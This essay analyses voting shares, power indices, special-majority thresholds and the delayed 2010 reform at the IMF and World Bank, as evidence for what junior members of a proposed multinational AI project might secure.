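# IMF and World Bank voting reform as evidence on what junior members of a dominated institution can secure

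## How the IMF and the World Bank distribute votes

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank provide evidence on what states get when a powerful state offers them a minority place in a joint institution. The United States, working with European countries, led the creation of both at the end of the Second World War, and almost every state has since joined. Members vote roughly in proportion to the money they have committed, and the United States has kept enough votes in both institutions to block any change to their charters.

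The two institutions are therefore a reasonable test of what a junior member can secure. A junior member here is a state with full formal membership whose votes alone can neither carry nor block a major decision. The rules and voting tables are public, and members have tried many times to change them, so there is a record of what worked. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence, because some governance proposals envisage a joint AI project, a single organisation that several states would own and that would develop the most advanced AI systems. One member, most plausibly the United States, would probably bring most of the computing power and expertise, and other governments would have to judge whether a minority place was worth having. A lender is very different from an AI developer, which limits the comparison, but few other institutions offer so long a record of states living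 with a dominant member, meaning one whose consent the institution needs.

### Who decides

The IMF exists to keep the international monetary system stable, and it lends to countries in financial crisis. The World Bank finances development. Its main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), has 189 members and lends to middle-income countries and some creditworthy poorer ones. A second arm, the International Development Association (IDA), has 175 members and gives cheap loans and grants to the poorest countries. In fiscal year 2025, the IBRD approved projects worth $40.8 billion and IDA approved projects worth $39.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress. A country's "World Bank" voting share usually means its share at the IBRD.

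Each institution has two boards. Every member has a seat on the Board of Governors and usually sends its finance minister or the head of its central bank. This board formally holds all the IMF's powers, but it normally meets once a year and delegates most business to the Executive Board, a resident body of 25 directors. The IMF's directors usually meet several times a week and work largely from papers that management and staff prepare.

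Few members have a director of their own. At the World Bank, China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States each appoint one, and the remaining members elect directors in groups. The IMF now elects all its directors, but the result is similar. In April 2025, the same six countries and Saudi Arabia each had a director to themselves, according to the appendices to the IMF's annual report (IMF 2025). Another 181 members shared the other 18 directors in groups of two to seventeen, called constituencies. Each constituency's director casts all its members' votes as a block. Three members took no part in the last election.

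African members recently gained a seat through this system. *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020), by the Bretton Woods Project, a civil-society group that monitors both institutions, reported two IMF directors for 46 sub-Saharan countries. Since November 2024 there have been three, and in April 2025 they represented 45 African members. Together they cast 4.63 per cent of all IMF votes, less than the 5.31 per cent that Germany's director casts for Germany alone. The extra seat eased the workload and added another African official to the board, but did not change the members' own votes.

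### Quotas, shares and the two formulas

Each IMF member is assigned a quota, which is the amount it must contribute. According to the IMF, the quota also sets most of the member's votes, guides how much it may borrow, and determines its share of any new special drawing rights (SDRs), the reserve assets that the IMF creates and distributes. The SDR is also the IMF's unit of account and was worth about $1.30 at the end of 2024. Because the quota affects both votes and finances, arguments about votes are always partly about money. A member that wants a larger vote has to contribute more, and the other members have to agree to a smaller relative share.

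The IBRD uses shares of capital instead of quotas. Members have paid in about $23 billion of its $327 billion in capital and guaranteed the other $304 billion, which the bank has never had to call. The US has paid in $3.9 billion and guaranteed $50.6 billion. The largest vote at the IBRD has therefore cost the US, its dominant member, rather little in cash so far, though the guarantee is a real liability.

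Both formulas add an equal allotment to an unequal one:

- **IMF:** basic votes, plus one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota. Basic votes for all members together make up 5.502 per cent of total votes.
- **IBRD:** basic votes, plus one vote for every share. Basic votes make up 5.55 per cent of the total, as the World Bank's *IBRD Voting Power* states.

The IMF had 5,041,052 votes in April 2025. Basic votes make up 5.502 per cent of these and are divided equally among 191 members, giving each about 1,452. The same calculation for the IBRD, using the World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* with data as of 16 April 2026, gives each of 189 members 857 basic votes. Members' remaining votes come from their quotas at the IMF and their shares at the IBRD. Malawi serves here as the low-income country.

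| Member | Basic votes | Votes from quota or shares | Total votes | Voting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IMF, 30 April 2025** | | | | |
| United States | 1,452 | 829,942 | 831,394 | 16.49% |
| China | 1,452 | 304,829 | 306,281 | 6.08% |
| Malawi | 1,452 | 1,388 | 2,840 | 0.06% |
| **IBRD, 16 April 2026** | | | | |
| United States | 857 | 465,462 | 466,319 | 15.98% |
| China | 857 | 166,859 | 167,716 | 5.75% |
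| Malawi | 857 | 1,722 | 2,579 | 0.09% |

The United States has about 290 times as many votes as Malawi at the IMF and about 180 times as many at the IBRD. Basic votes make up more than half of Malawi's IMF votes but a negligible share of the United States' votes there.

The IMF figures are a year older than the IBRD ones but still appear to hold. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*, reported in August 2026 that Ethiopia had a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes. The formula gives the same total (3,007 plus 1,452), as does the 2025 table. Members agreed in 2023 to raise all quotas by half, but in May 2026 too few had consented for the increase to take effect, and the Executive Board moved the deadline to 15 November that month, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

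Published figures for the US share at the IBRD differ more, from about 15.8 to 16.1 per cent. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gave 15.84 per cent in January 2025 and 16.07 per cent that December. The World Bank's *United States* page showed 16.05 per cent on 1 April 2026, two weeks before the official table showed 15.98. These figures can all be right for their dates, because members receive votes as they subscribe to additional shares, and each subscription slightly changes every other member's percentage. The figure to use is 15.98 per cent, since the April 2026 table is the latest full official one.

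The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* overstates the United States' voting power at the IMF. It gives the country 17.43 per cent of total votes, which is close to its share of quotas. Basic votes make its voting share about a percentage point lower than its quota share.

Neither formula guarantees that votes follow the size of economies. China produced 17.7 per cent of world output in 2024, up from 3.6 per cent in 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) finds that China has the widest gap between output and votes of any member. The United States also has fewer votes than its output would suggest. According to the Congressional Research Service, Washington chose to let its share fall as new members joined, which reduced its financial commitment, while protecting its veto.

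Even lenders can use other formulas to distribute votes. At IDA, where votes depend on membership as well as on donors' commitments, the United States has provided 19.56 per cent of all donor commitments since 1960 but held 9.56 per cent of the votes at the end of 2025, according to the World Bank's *Voting Power of Member Countries*. Malawi held 0.21 per cent, more than twice its share at the IBRD. Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025) describes how the bank's guarantee arm, the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, adds "parity votes" that equalise power between two categories of members regardless of the capital each has supplied. Founders of a new institution could therefore accept the largest contribution from one state without giving it a matching share of votes, if that state agreed.

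### What each decision requires

The power a voting share gives depends on the threshold a decision has to reach. Ordinary business needs half of the votes, while certain listed decisions need a special majority, which is set above half.

| Votes required | IMF | IBRD |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Loans, policy decisions and most daily business | Individual projects |
| 70 per cent | Some financial decisions, such as the rates it charges borrowers | |
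| 75 per cent | | An increase in the bank's capital |
| 85 per cent | Changes to quotas; amendments to the charter | Amendments to the charter |

The United States, the dominant member, has a veto over decisions that require 85 per cent of the votes. It can block them by itself because all other members together have only 83.51 per cent of the votes in the IMF and 84.02 per cent in the IBRD. No other single member has 15 per cent in either institution.

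That veto does not extend to loans and policy decisions, which a simple majority can approve. These are substantive by any ordinary meaning, so Bretton Woods Project overstated the veto's reach when it wrote in 2020 that IMF votes on "substantive issues" need 85 per cent. The quota increase itself does need 85 per cent, but extending its deadlines needed only a simple majority. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ* put an earlier extension to the Executive Board as a decision for "a majority of the votes cast". The Board typically works by consensus and seldom counts votes, but directors know from the thresholds what would happen if consensus failed.

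An ordinary IMF decision needs a majority of the votes cast, so absent members are not counted. An amendment needs 85 per cent of all the votes that exist, so a large member that does not reply has the same effect as one that refuses. Three-fifths of members must also accept an amendment, which is one of the few places in the rules where Malawi counts for as much as the United States. This meant 113 countries when the 2010 reform package was awaiting US approval (Congressional Research Service 2012), and with 191 members it means 115.

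### The decline of basic votes and the 2008 reform

Basic votes, which every IMF member receives in equal number, shrank for decades as a share of the total. The IMF's founders gave each member 250, which together made up about a tenth of all votes. That number stayed fixed while each general increase in quotas gave members more votes according to their size. New members brought 250 basic votes each, but not enough joined to keep the share from falling, and by the mid-2000s it was only about 2 per cent. *The Governance*, a paper on the IMF hosted on the website of the Group of 24, a caucus of developing countries, names this decline as one cause of the skewed distribution of votes between industrial and developing countries.

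In 2005 IMF staff discussed three remedies outside a general rise in quotas: raising the quotas of selected members with no offset elsewhere, raising some while other members volunteered to accept less, and increasing basic votes. The package that the Executive Board endorsed on 28 March 2008 had five parts (IMF 2008): a first round of selective quota increases, made in 2006 for China, Korea, Mexico and Turkey; a new quota formula; a second round of increases based on that formula; more basic votes; and extra resources for the two African directors, whose constituencies were unusually large. The new formula took some account of output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices, as developing countries had long wanted.

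The reform of basic votes roughly tripled each member's allotment, from 250 to about 740 on the totals that the IMF published once the reform was in force. It also set basic votes at 5.502 per cent of all votes instead of a fixed number per member, so they now grow whenever quotas do. This second change has probably been worth more. Had the allotment stayed at 250, basic votes would today make up about 1 per cent of the IMF's total, and Malawi's voting share would be 0.03 per cent instead of 0.06. The new rule protects junior members from further erosion without a new negotiation each time, but it did not restore basic votes to their original tenth of the total.

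Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank shareholding review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025) doubts that a further increase in basic votes would help junior members, and notes that even if the World Bank doubled or tripled their proportion, the great majority of votes would still depend on capital. Malawi is an example. Based on the official table, if the IBRD tripled basic votes to 16.65 per cent of the total and left shareholdings alone, Malawi's voting share would rise from 0.09 to 0.14 per cent, which would not let it do anything alone that it cannot do now.

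Increasing basic votes would affect the United States more than that argument implies. Doubling them would reduce the US share at the IBRD to about 15.07 per cent, just enough to keep the veto. Tripling them would reduce it to about 14.2 per cent at the IBRD and about 14.6 per cent at the IMF, too little for the United States to block an amendment alone. But the charters set the rules on basic votes, so either change would require an amendment, which needs 85 per cent of the votes and therefore US consent.

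## What a small share of votes can decide or block

A member's voting share can be a poor guide to how often its votes change a result. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) gives an example in which three members have 4, 2 and 1 votes and a decision needs 4 of the 7. The largest member decides everything alone, so the other two, with three-sevenths of the votes between them, can never affect the outcome, even by voting together.

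Luxembourg similarly had no power in the European Economic Community's weighted votes from 1958 to 1972, as Leech and Leech (2003) point out in *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions*. France, Italy and West Germany had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other five members cast exactly 11 in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

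### Measuring voting power

Power indices measure how often a member's vote decides the result. They consider every possible combination of yes and no votes and count each member's "swings". A member has a swing when a group of other members falls short of the threshold without it and reaches the threshold with it. Two indices are in common use:

- **Banzhaf index:** βᵢ = ηᵢ ÷ (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ), where ηᵢ is the number of swings that member i has. The index is the member's share of all swings.
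- **Shapley–Shubik index:** φᵢ = Σ s!(n − s − 1)! ÷ n!, where n is the number of members. The sum covers every group that gives member i a swing, and s is the size of that group before i joins. If members vote yes one after another, in every possible order, the index is the share of orders in which member i's vote is the one that reaches the threshold.

Suppose members A, B, C and D have 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes. With a threshold of 51, seven groups can pass a decision: AB, AC, ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD and all four. A is essential to five of these groups, and B and C to three each. D is essential only to BCD, which has 60 votes with D and 50 without. Each case in which a member is essential counts as a swing. A has five of the 12 swings, so its Banzhaf index is 5/12.

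With a threshold of 85, a decision passes when A, B and C all vote for it, and only then, so D's vote never changes the result.

| Member | Votes | Swings at 51 | Index at 51 | Swings at 85 | Index at 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 41.7% | 2 | 33.3% |
| B | 30 | 3 | 25.0% | 2 | 33.3% |
| C | 20 | 3 | 25.0% | 2 | 33.3% |
| D | 10 | 1 | 8.3% | 0 | 0% |

The Shapley–Shubik index gives the same percentages here. At 51, every swing has a weight of 2/24, so A's five swings total 10/24. At 85, a swing in ABC has a weight of 2/24 and a swing in the full group has a weight of 6/24, so A, B and C each get 8/24.

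Raising the threshold makes A, B and C equal because each now has a veto. D loses the little power it had. Decisions also become harder to reach, since only 2 of the 16 possible combinations of members can pass one, down from 7.

The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices diverge sharply when one large member faces many small ones, as at the IMF. In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2025) gives one member 20 per cent of the votes and divides the rest equally among 200 others. At a 50 per cent threshold, the large member's index is 97.7 per cent on Banzhaf and 24.9 per cent on Shapley–Shubik. Petróczy uses the Banzhaf index for the IMF. The economist Dennis Leech (2002) also uses it in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, partly because his earlier work on company shareholders found that it fitted independent evidence better.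 That is a reasonable ground for preferring it, but the results below still depend on the choice of index.

### The power of the United States

The IMF had 178 members in 1999, and their votes could combine in more ways than any computer could list, a number 54 digits long. Leech therefore used an algorithm that handled the eight largest members separately from the others. Petróczy used a newer program and the votes of all 191 current members.

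| Body and year of votes | Source | US voting share | US index at 50% | US index at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF Board of Governors, 1999 | Leech | 17.55% | 25.40% | 3.57% |
| IMF Executive Board, 1999 | Leech | 17.53% | 22.27% | 6.45% |
| IMF Executive Board, 2003 | Leech and Leech | 17.11% | 21.50% | |
| World Bank Executive Board, 2003 | Leech and Leech | 16.41% | 20.18% | |
| IMF Board of Governors, 2025 | Petróczy | 16.49% | 23.26% | 2.91% |

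On ordinary decisions, the United States has more power than its voting share implies, and every other member has slightly less. In 1999 Japan had 6.30 per cent of the votes on the Board of Governors but a power index of 5.55 per cent. The United States has extra power because the many small votes largely cancel out when members vote independently, so a single block of about a sixth of the votes often settles the result. Leech calculated that the IMF would have had to cut the US voting share to 14.06 per cent to give the United States 17.55 per cent of the power over ordinary decisions.

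The table leaves out one result, Leech and Leech's estimate that the US index on the IMF's Board of Governors was 20.43 per cent in 2003. This is probably too low, since Petróczy finds a higher index for 2025, when the US voting share was smaller. Leech and Leech's equivalent figure for the World Bank, 19.49 per cent, comes from the same program and may also be too low.

When a decision needs 85 per cent of the votes, the United States can block it alone, whereas a proposal opposed only by Japan passes with about 94 per cent. The Banzhaf indices for this majority are a misleading guide to who can stop a decision. In 1999 the US index was 3.573 per cent and Japan's 3.565, while Austria, with 0.90 per cent of the votes, had 1.35. The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. On that assumption, a proposal would reach 85 per cent about once in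 80,000 votes, and would then usually pass so narrowly that losing Japan's votes would defeat it almost as surely as losing those of the United States. Real proposals reach a vote after negotiation, usually with most members in favour.

Petróczy finds that a threshold of 58 or 59 per cent would bring members' power closest to their voting shares, and argues that thresholds are generally easier to change than votes. At the IMF, changing the threshold would be no easier, because the charter sets the thresholds and an amendment needs US consent.

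### Members that share a director

A director who represents a constituency can put its members' differing views on record but cannot split their vote. To estimate each member's power under this rule, Leech and Leech assumed that each constituency decided its position by majority vote, then multiplied the member's power within its constituency by the constituency's power on the board. In 2003 Brazil, Canada, India, Italy and Switzerland each had more than half the votes in their own constituencies, so by this measure their partners had no power. Including a few members of other constituencies, 41 countries had no power in at least one of the two institutions. They made up 22 per cent of the membership and held about 4.3 per cent of the IMF's votes.

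Small members could have no influence even in a constituency without a single dominant member. Spain, Venezuela and Mexico had between 26,000 and 31,000 IMF votes each, and shared a director with five Central American countries that had about 9,300 in total. Any two of the three large members had a majority, but one large member and all five small ones did not, so the Central American votes could never change the result of a majority vote within the constituency.

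In the model, some middle-sized European states gain voting power under the two-stage system. Belgium's absolute index, the proportion of all possible votes in which it would be decisive, rose from 0.076 on the IMF's Board of Governors to 0.136. Poland's fell from 0.023 to zero because it shared a director with Switzerland.

Constituencies do not normally work this way. They have few formal rules, some rotate the post of director, and a director may consult members whose votes are not needed. The study therefore shows how little a small member could insist on, which may be less than it gets in practice. The 2003 results are also out of date for some countries. Switzerland then had 56 per cent of the votes in its group of eight. It would have 45 per cent in the same group with 2025 votes, so Poland's votes could now affect the outcome. India's position has hardly changed, as it would have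 86 per cent of the votes in its old group with Bangladesh, Bhutan and Sri Lanka.

### The 85 per cent threshold

The American plan for the IMF included special majorities from the beginning. In 1943 the United States proposed that major decisions require four-fifths of the votes. It expected to hold about a third, enough for a veto. The British delegation, led by the economist John Maynard Keynes, preferred simple majorities. Keynes warned that a high threshold would also let others obstruct the United States. For example, gold-producing countries might prevent it from changing the dollar's value in gold even when far too much gold was flowing into the country.

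The American view prevailed, and the threshold later rose as the US share of votes fell. According to Leech, the IMF raised the threshold for decisions such as quota increases from 80 to 85 per cent in 1969 so that the United States could reduce its financial contribution and keep its veto. In 1978 the Second Amendment to the IMF's charter extended the 85 per cent requirement to charter amendments, and the World Bank made the same change in 1989. Without these changes the United States would have lost its veto by the end of the century, since it held only 17.55 per cent of IMF votes in 1999.

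Other members had to agree to the higher threshold, and they gained from it because a group can now block a decision with more than 15 per cent of the votes, where it used to need more than 20. The change also made it harder for the United States to get its own proposals through. Leech measures this trade-off with two indices devised by the sociologist James Coleman. A member's power to prevent action is the proportion of successful votes it could have defeated by switching sides, and its power to initiate action is the proportion of failed votes it could have turned into successes.

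With a voting threshold of 50 per cent, the United States scored 76 per cent in 1999 for both its power to prevent action and its power to initiate it, while Japan scored 17 per cent. At a threshold of 85 per cent, the US power to prevent action was complete, but its power to initiate action was about 0.001 per cent. Leech concludes that the United States would have more influence if the IMF made every decision by simple majority.

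This conclusion goes too far. The tiny figure comes from the same assumption of random voting, whereas in practice members have agreed to several general quota increases. Loans and most policy decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States gives up little power to get proposals passed there. On quotas and the charter, a country that largely likes the existing rules has good reason to value a veto more than the ability to change them. But Keynes's basic point still holds, because the threshold gives other members a way to block US proposals.

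### Which groups can block a decision

Using the votes that Petróczy lists for each member, a group needs 756,158 votes to block an IMF decision that requires 85 per cent.

| Group | Share of IMF votes | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|
| The European Union's 27 members | 25.52% | Yes |
| Japan, Germany and France | 15.48% | Yes |
| Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa | 14.15% | No |
| The same five and Indonesia | 15.10% | Yes |
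| 25 low-income countries | 1.95% | No |

The low-income group consists of the IMF members that the World Bank placed in its lowest income category for 2024–25. Adding more poor countries would do little to help the group block a decision, because it would take the smallest 145 or so of the 191 members to reach 15 per cent of the votes. Middle-sized and large economies therefore get nearly all the benefit of the power to block.

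Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, known together as BRICS, are about 43,000 votes short of being able to block an IMF quota increase or charter amendment. That is slightly fewer votes than Indonesia has, and Indonesia joined the group in 2025. With its other recent members, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, BRICS has 16.84 per cent of IMF votes, a little more than the United States. If all ten voted together, they could block either measure.

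The one exception to small members' weakness is that a charter amendment also needs the acceptance of three-fifths of members. Any 77 members can therefore block an amendment, however few votes they have, and the 77 smallest have less than 4 per cent of the votes between them. This rule does not protect them against an unwelcome quota decision.

Cases in which groups have used this power are much harder to find. Leech and Leech identify several groups that could block a decision, but give no example of one that did. The nearest case is probably a meeting of ministers in Madrid in October 1994. The large industrial countries proposed a limited new issue of SDRs, which needed 85 per cent of the votes. Developing countries wanted a larger issue and refused to support the proposal, and it lapsed.

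Such cases may be rare because a group that can block has to agree on what it opposes. EU members together have easily enough votes to block, but they are spread across several constituencies, some of which include non-European countries. They can still vote together on the Board of Governors, where each member casts its own votes, but the split makes a common position harder to prepare. BRICS members also have conflicting interests. China would gain from many proposals to match votes more closely to economic output, while some of its partners could lose. The United States can block alone, which is the main practical difference between its veto and the power of a group with the same number of votes.

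The power to block may still matter when it is rarely used, because governments may drop a proposal once they know that a large group will oppose it. Such cases leave little public trace, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

Small members would gain more from a rule that ordinary decisions need a majority of countries as well as a majority of votes. Bretton Woods Project's *Double majority decision making at the IMF* (2007) discusses a proposal to require a majority of votes and a second majority in which either each director or each member country counts equally. If countries were counted, 96 of the 191 members could block a loan or policy decision however few votes they had. Blocking an ordinary decision now takes about half of the votes cast. The United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom together have 52.2 per cent of the votes, so they can pass one even if every other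 member objects.

### Whether votes matter when boards decide by consensus

The main objection to all these calculations is that the boards usually decide by consensus, partly to avoid open confrontation, so counting hypothetical votes may show little about who has influence. In a debate about the European Union, the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis made the broader criticism that power indices leave out members' preferences and therefore cannot explain their behavior.

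Leech replies that the indices are meant for designing institutions rather than predicting behaviour. He also argues that members bargain with the likely result of a vote in mind. They seldom need to vote because everyone already knows how strong each side is. Large shareholders influence a company's managers similarly, even if contested ballots are rare at its annual meeting.

Some direct evidence supports this reply. According to Leech and Leech, who draw on work by the political scientist Ngaire Woods, participants keep an informal tally of weighted votes during a discussion and treat a consensus as reached once there are enough votes for the required majority. More recently, in April 2026, the IMF explained that "a majority of our membership by voting power" had established relations with Venezuela, which allowed the IMF to resume dealings with the country. The IMF counted members' positions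 by their votes rather than by the number of countries.

This evidence supports the view that voting shares affect decisions made by consensus. It does not show that a Banzhaf index measures the effect accurately, because the index leaves out members' allies and interests. The simpler calculations of who can pass or block a decision are more reliable, since they need no assumption about how members will vote.

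Consensus could still help small members if it gave them a chance to persuade others. G-24 (2023) argues that developing countries have too few votes on the boards for a proper incentive to join discussions, and too little capacity to prepare and lobby. A director with few votes can still offer a good argument or useful information, but directors who already have a majority do not need that director's agreement.

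## The 2010 IMF reform and the wait for the US Congress

In December 2010, governors with 95.32 per cent of the IMF's votes approved a package that doubled quotas and gave several large developing countries a bigger share of them. The US government had helped to design the package and voted for it, but US law also required the consent of Congress, which did not give it until December 2015. The countries that stood to gain therefore waited about five years after the vote for the package to come into force, in January 2016.

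### The bargain in the G20

By 2010 few openly defended the distribution of votes. The IMF's March policy paper, *Fourteenth General Review of Quotas* (2010), reported widespread dissatisfaction with quota and voting shares, mainly because they lagged behind the growth of developing economies. It described the 2008 reform as a first step.

Most of the bargaining took place in the G20, a forum of 19 large economies and the European Union. The financial crisis had left the IMF short of money, and in 2009 its members agreed to enlarge the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a set of standing credit lines from some of them to the IMF. In September 2009, G20 leaders meeting in Pittsburgh promised to shift at least 5 per cent of quota shares to "dynamic" developing countries, broadly those whose economies had outgrown their quotas.

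G20 finance ministers and central bank governors settled the main terms in Gyeongju, Korea, on 23 October 2010. The IMF's *G20 Agreement on Quotas and Governance* explains that the Executive Board then had to discuss these terms. The Executive Board endorsed the package on 5 November, and the Board of Governors finished voting on 15 December. Most of the IMF's 187 members had no seat of their own in the G20, so their directors received the proposal after the largest economies had agreed on it.

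The United States pushed for the reform. Edwin Truman, a former senior US official, called the Obama administration the reform's "principal architect", according to *After Lengthy Delay, Congress Approves IMF Governance Reforms* (2016). This legal commentary also cites a news report that Europe gave up two board seats under American pressure.

The package contained:

- a doubling of quotas to SDR 476.8 billion, with a corresponding cut in the NAB;
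- a realignment in favour of dynamic developing countries, which also preserved the shares of the poorest members;
- an Executive Board of elected directors only, where the five largest members had each appointed one;
- two fewer board seats for advanced European countries;
- a second alternate director for constituencies of seven or more members, including both African ones;
- a review of the quota formula by January 2013, and the next General Review of Quotas by January 2014, two years early.

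The 2010 quota increase was proportionally larger than any before it. The next largest, in 1958–59, was 60.7 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms*.

### Who gained votes

The IMF's *Illustration of Proposed Quota and Voting Shares* (2010) gives the expected result for every member. The "before" columns below show the shares that members agreed in 2008, which took effect in March 2011. All figures are percentages.

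| Member or group | Quota share before | Quota share after | Voting share before | Voting share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.67 | 17.41 | 16.73 | 16.48 |
| China | 4.00 | 6.39 | 3.81 | 6.07 |
| India | 2.44 | 2.75 | 2.34 | 2.63 |
| Brazil | 1.78 | 2.32 | 1.71 | 2.22 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.93 | 2.10 | 2.80 | 2.01 |
| Africa | 4.9 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Low-income countries | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
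| All emerging and developing countries | 39.5 | 42.3 | 42.1 | 44.7 |

China moved from sixth place to third among the IMF's shareholders. The United States lost a quarter of a percentage point of its voting share but kept its veto. Both countries' actual voting shares in April 2025 were within about 0.01 percentage points of the projections.

The IMF presented the package as a shift of more than 6 per cent of quota shares. Under-represented countries of all kinds did gain 6.2 percentage points, and dynamic developing countries gained 6.0. But developing countries as a group gained only 2.8 points of quota share and 2.6 points of votes, because those outside the dynamic group lost 3.2 points of quota share.

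According to the IMF's report at the time, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then its managing director, told journalists that half of the shift in quota shares came from advanced economies, a third from oil producers such as Saudi Arabia and the rest from other emerging countries. About half of the shift was therefore from some developing countries to others.

Even the net figure overstates the gain for most developing countries. China gained 2.4 points of quota share, and Korea and Singapore, which the IMF's table also counts as developing countries, gained another 0.6 points combined. The remaining developing countries together lost about 0.2 points of both quota share and voting share. Africa's voting share fell by 0.6 points, mainly because the shares of Nigeria, South Africa and Algeria fell.

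The protection for the poorest members only kept their share from falling. Malawi's voting share was 0.057 per cent both before and after the reform. The IMF said that 110 countries would gain or keep their quota share, but 49 of these only kept it. The other 77 members lost some of theirs.

The less celebrated 2008 reform did more than the 2010 reform for the votes of small members. It tripled basic votes, which raised the low-income group's voting share from 4.0 to 4.5 per cent even though the group's quota share fell. It also raised the voting share of developing countries as a whole by 2.7 percentage points, slightly more than the 2010 package did. A realignment based on economic size mainly benefits members whose economies have become large, and in 2010 the main beneficiary was China.

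### Why the package needed Congress

The governors' vote did not put the new quotas into force. Their resolution set conditions, and US law added another:

1. Members with at least 70 per cent of quotas had to consent in writing to their own increases.
2. The amendment that created an all-elected board had to be in force, as did the 2008 amendment on basic votes, which met this condition in March 2011.
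3. For the board amendment to enter into force, three-fifths of members (113 of 188) with 85 per cent of total votes had to accept it.
4. Under a US statute, 22 U.S.C. 286c, neither the president nor any agency could accept an amendment or consent to a change in the US quota unless Congress authorised it by law.

The United States had 16.74 per cent of the votes during the wait, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017). All other members together had 83.26 per cent, so even if every one of them had accepted the amendment, they would have been 1.74 percentage points short of the 85 per cent required.

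The amendment itself mattered little to the United States, which would elect its director instead of appointing one. It was important because the resolution made the new quotas depend on it. By July 2012, members holding 72.19 per cent of quotas, not including the United States, had consented to their increases. Without that condition, the new quotas could have started to take effect that summer.

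The United States had insisted on this link. In the Bretton Woods Project's *Impasse at the IMF* (2015), the political economists Robert Wade and Jakob Vestergaard give two reasons, based on five days of interviews at the IMF. If other members' quotas rose before Congress approved the US increase, the US share would fall and the country would lose its veto. The link also put pressure on European governments, because the United States could hold back the quota increase if they were slow to give up their two seats.

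The United States risked losing its veto. If every other member had moved to its new quota while the United States kept its old one, the US voting share would have fallen to about 9 per cent, based on the IMF's planned quotas. China would have had less than 7 per cent, also too little for a veto, so for a time no single member could have blocked a charter amendment.

The IMF's governors had to approve the quota increase by an 85 per cent majority, so it could not have passed without the US governor's vote. Wade and Vestergaard write that the increase did not need such a majority, but that was true only after the governors approved it in December 2010. The administration thus voted for the package and, through the link, ensured that none of it could take effect until Congress agreed as well.

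### Which members were late

The IMF asked members to complete the reform by its annual meetings in October 2012. They missed this target, but at first the United States was only one of many late members. The table takes its figures from the IMF (2012) for July and December 2012, the IMF (2013) for July 2013 and the Congressional Research Service for March 2015. The last column adds the United States' 16.74 per cent of votes.

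| Date | Members that had accepted the amendment | Their share of votes | Share with the United States added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2012 | 88 | 58.64% | 75.4% |
| 14 December 2012 | 129 | 70.2% | 86.9% |
| 17 July 2013 | 140 | 75.69% | 92.4% |
| 4 March 2015 | 146 | 77.07% | 93.8% |

In July 2012, US acceptance would not have been enough to complete the reform. Canada, Russia and Saudi Arabia had not accepted the amendment either, although Russia was one of the countries that would gain votes. By December, the United States could have completed the reform alone. The membership in general was therefore responsible for roughly two of the five years of delay, and the United States for the other three.

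A two-year wait was not unusual. Governors approved the 2008 reform in April of that year, but by June 2010 only 78 countries had accepted its amendment, according to the IMF. It took effect in March 2011. Given that record, the 2010 package would probably have missed its target by a few months even if Congress had cooperated.

Several other members had still not ratified the reform when Congress acted in December 2015. Many accounts, including *Here's Why Congress' Decision to Ratify IMF Reform is Important* (Montanino 2015), wrongly say that all of them had. On 14 December, four days before Congress acted, 21 members, including the United States, had not consented to their quota increases, according to the IMF. Even more had not accepted the amendment, and 39 of the 188 members, among them Nigeria, Venezuela and the United Arab Emirates, still had not done so on 21 January 2016.

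These countries did not cause the delay, because they had only about 6 per cent of the votes between them and their acceptance could not have replaced that of the United States. All the other large members had ratified, and from late 2012 only US consent could bring the reform into force.

### The argument in Congress

The administration did not formally request the reform until its fiscal year 2014 budget, which came out in 2013, more than two years after the governors' vote and after the October 2012 target had passed. Before then, it had asked members of Congress to introduce legislation. The next two budgets repeated the request.

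During the euro area's debt crisis, some members of Congress introduced bills in both the House and the Senate to withdraw money that Congress had committed to the IMF in 2009. The bills did not pass, but they help to explain why the administration hesitated.

Congress declined to approve the reform in January 2014. In response, Truman (2014) warned of damage to the country's reputation in *IMF Reform Is Waiting on the United States*. That spring, supporters added the reform to the Senate's version of a bill to help Ukraine, but the Senate removed it before passage. The spending legislation of December 2014 left it out again. In *What Next for the IMF?*, Truman (2015) counted four failed attempts and concluded that the delay might be indefinite.

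Supporters had argued that the Ukraine crisis showed the IMF needed the reform. Bretton Woods Project's *Developing countries seek new path for Fund governance reform* (2014) notes that the IMF agreed a $17 billion loan programme for Ukraine at the end of April. The loan weakened this argument, because the IMF had managed to lend without the new quotas.

Opponents' first objection was that the reform was unnecessary, because the IMF had already found other money and Europe was rich enough to deal with its own crisis. Some developing countries also resented the scale of IMF lending to Europe, but saw it as a reason to realign voting power more urgently. They thought that European governments had used their excessive voting power to help one another.

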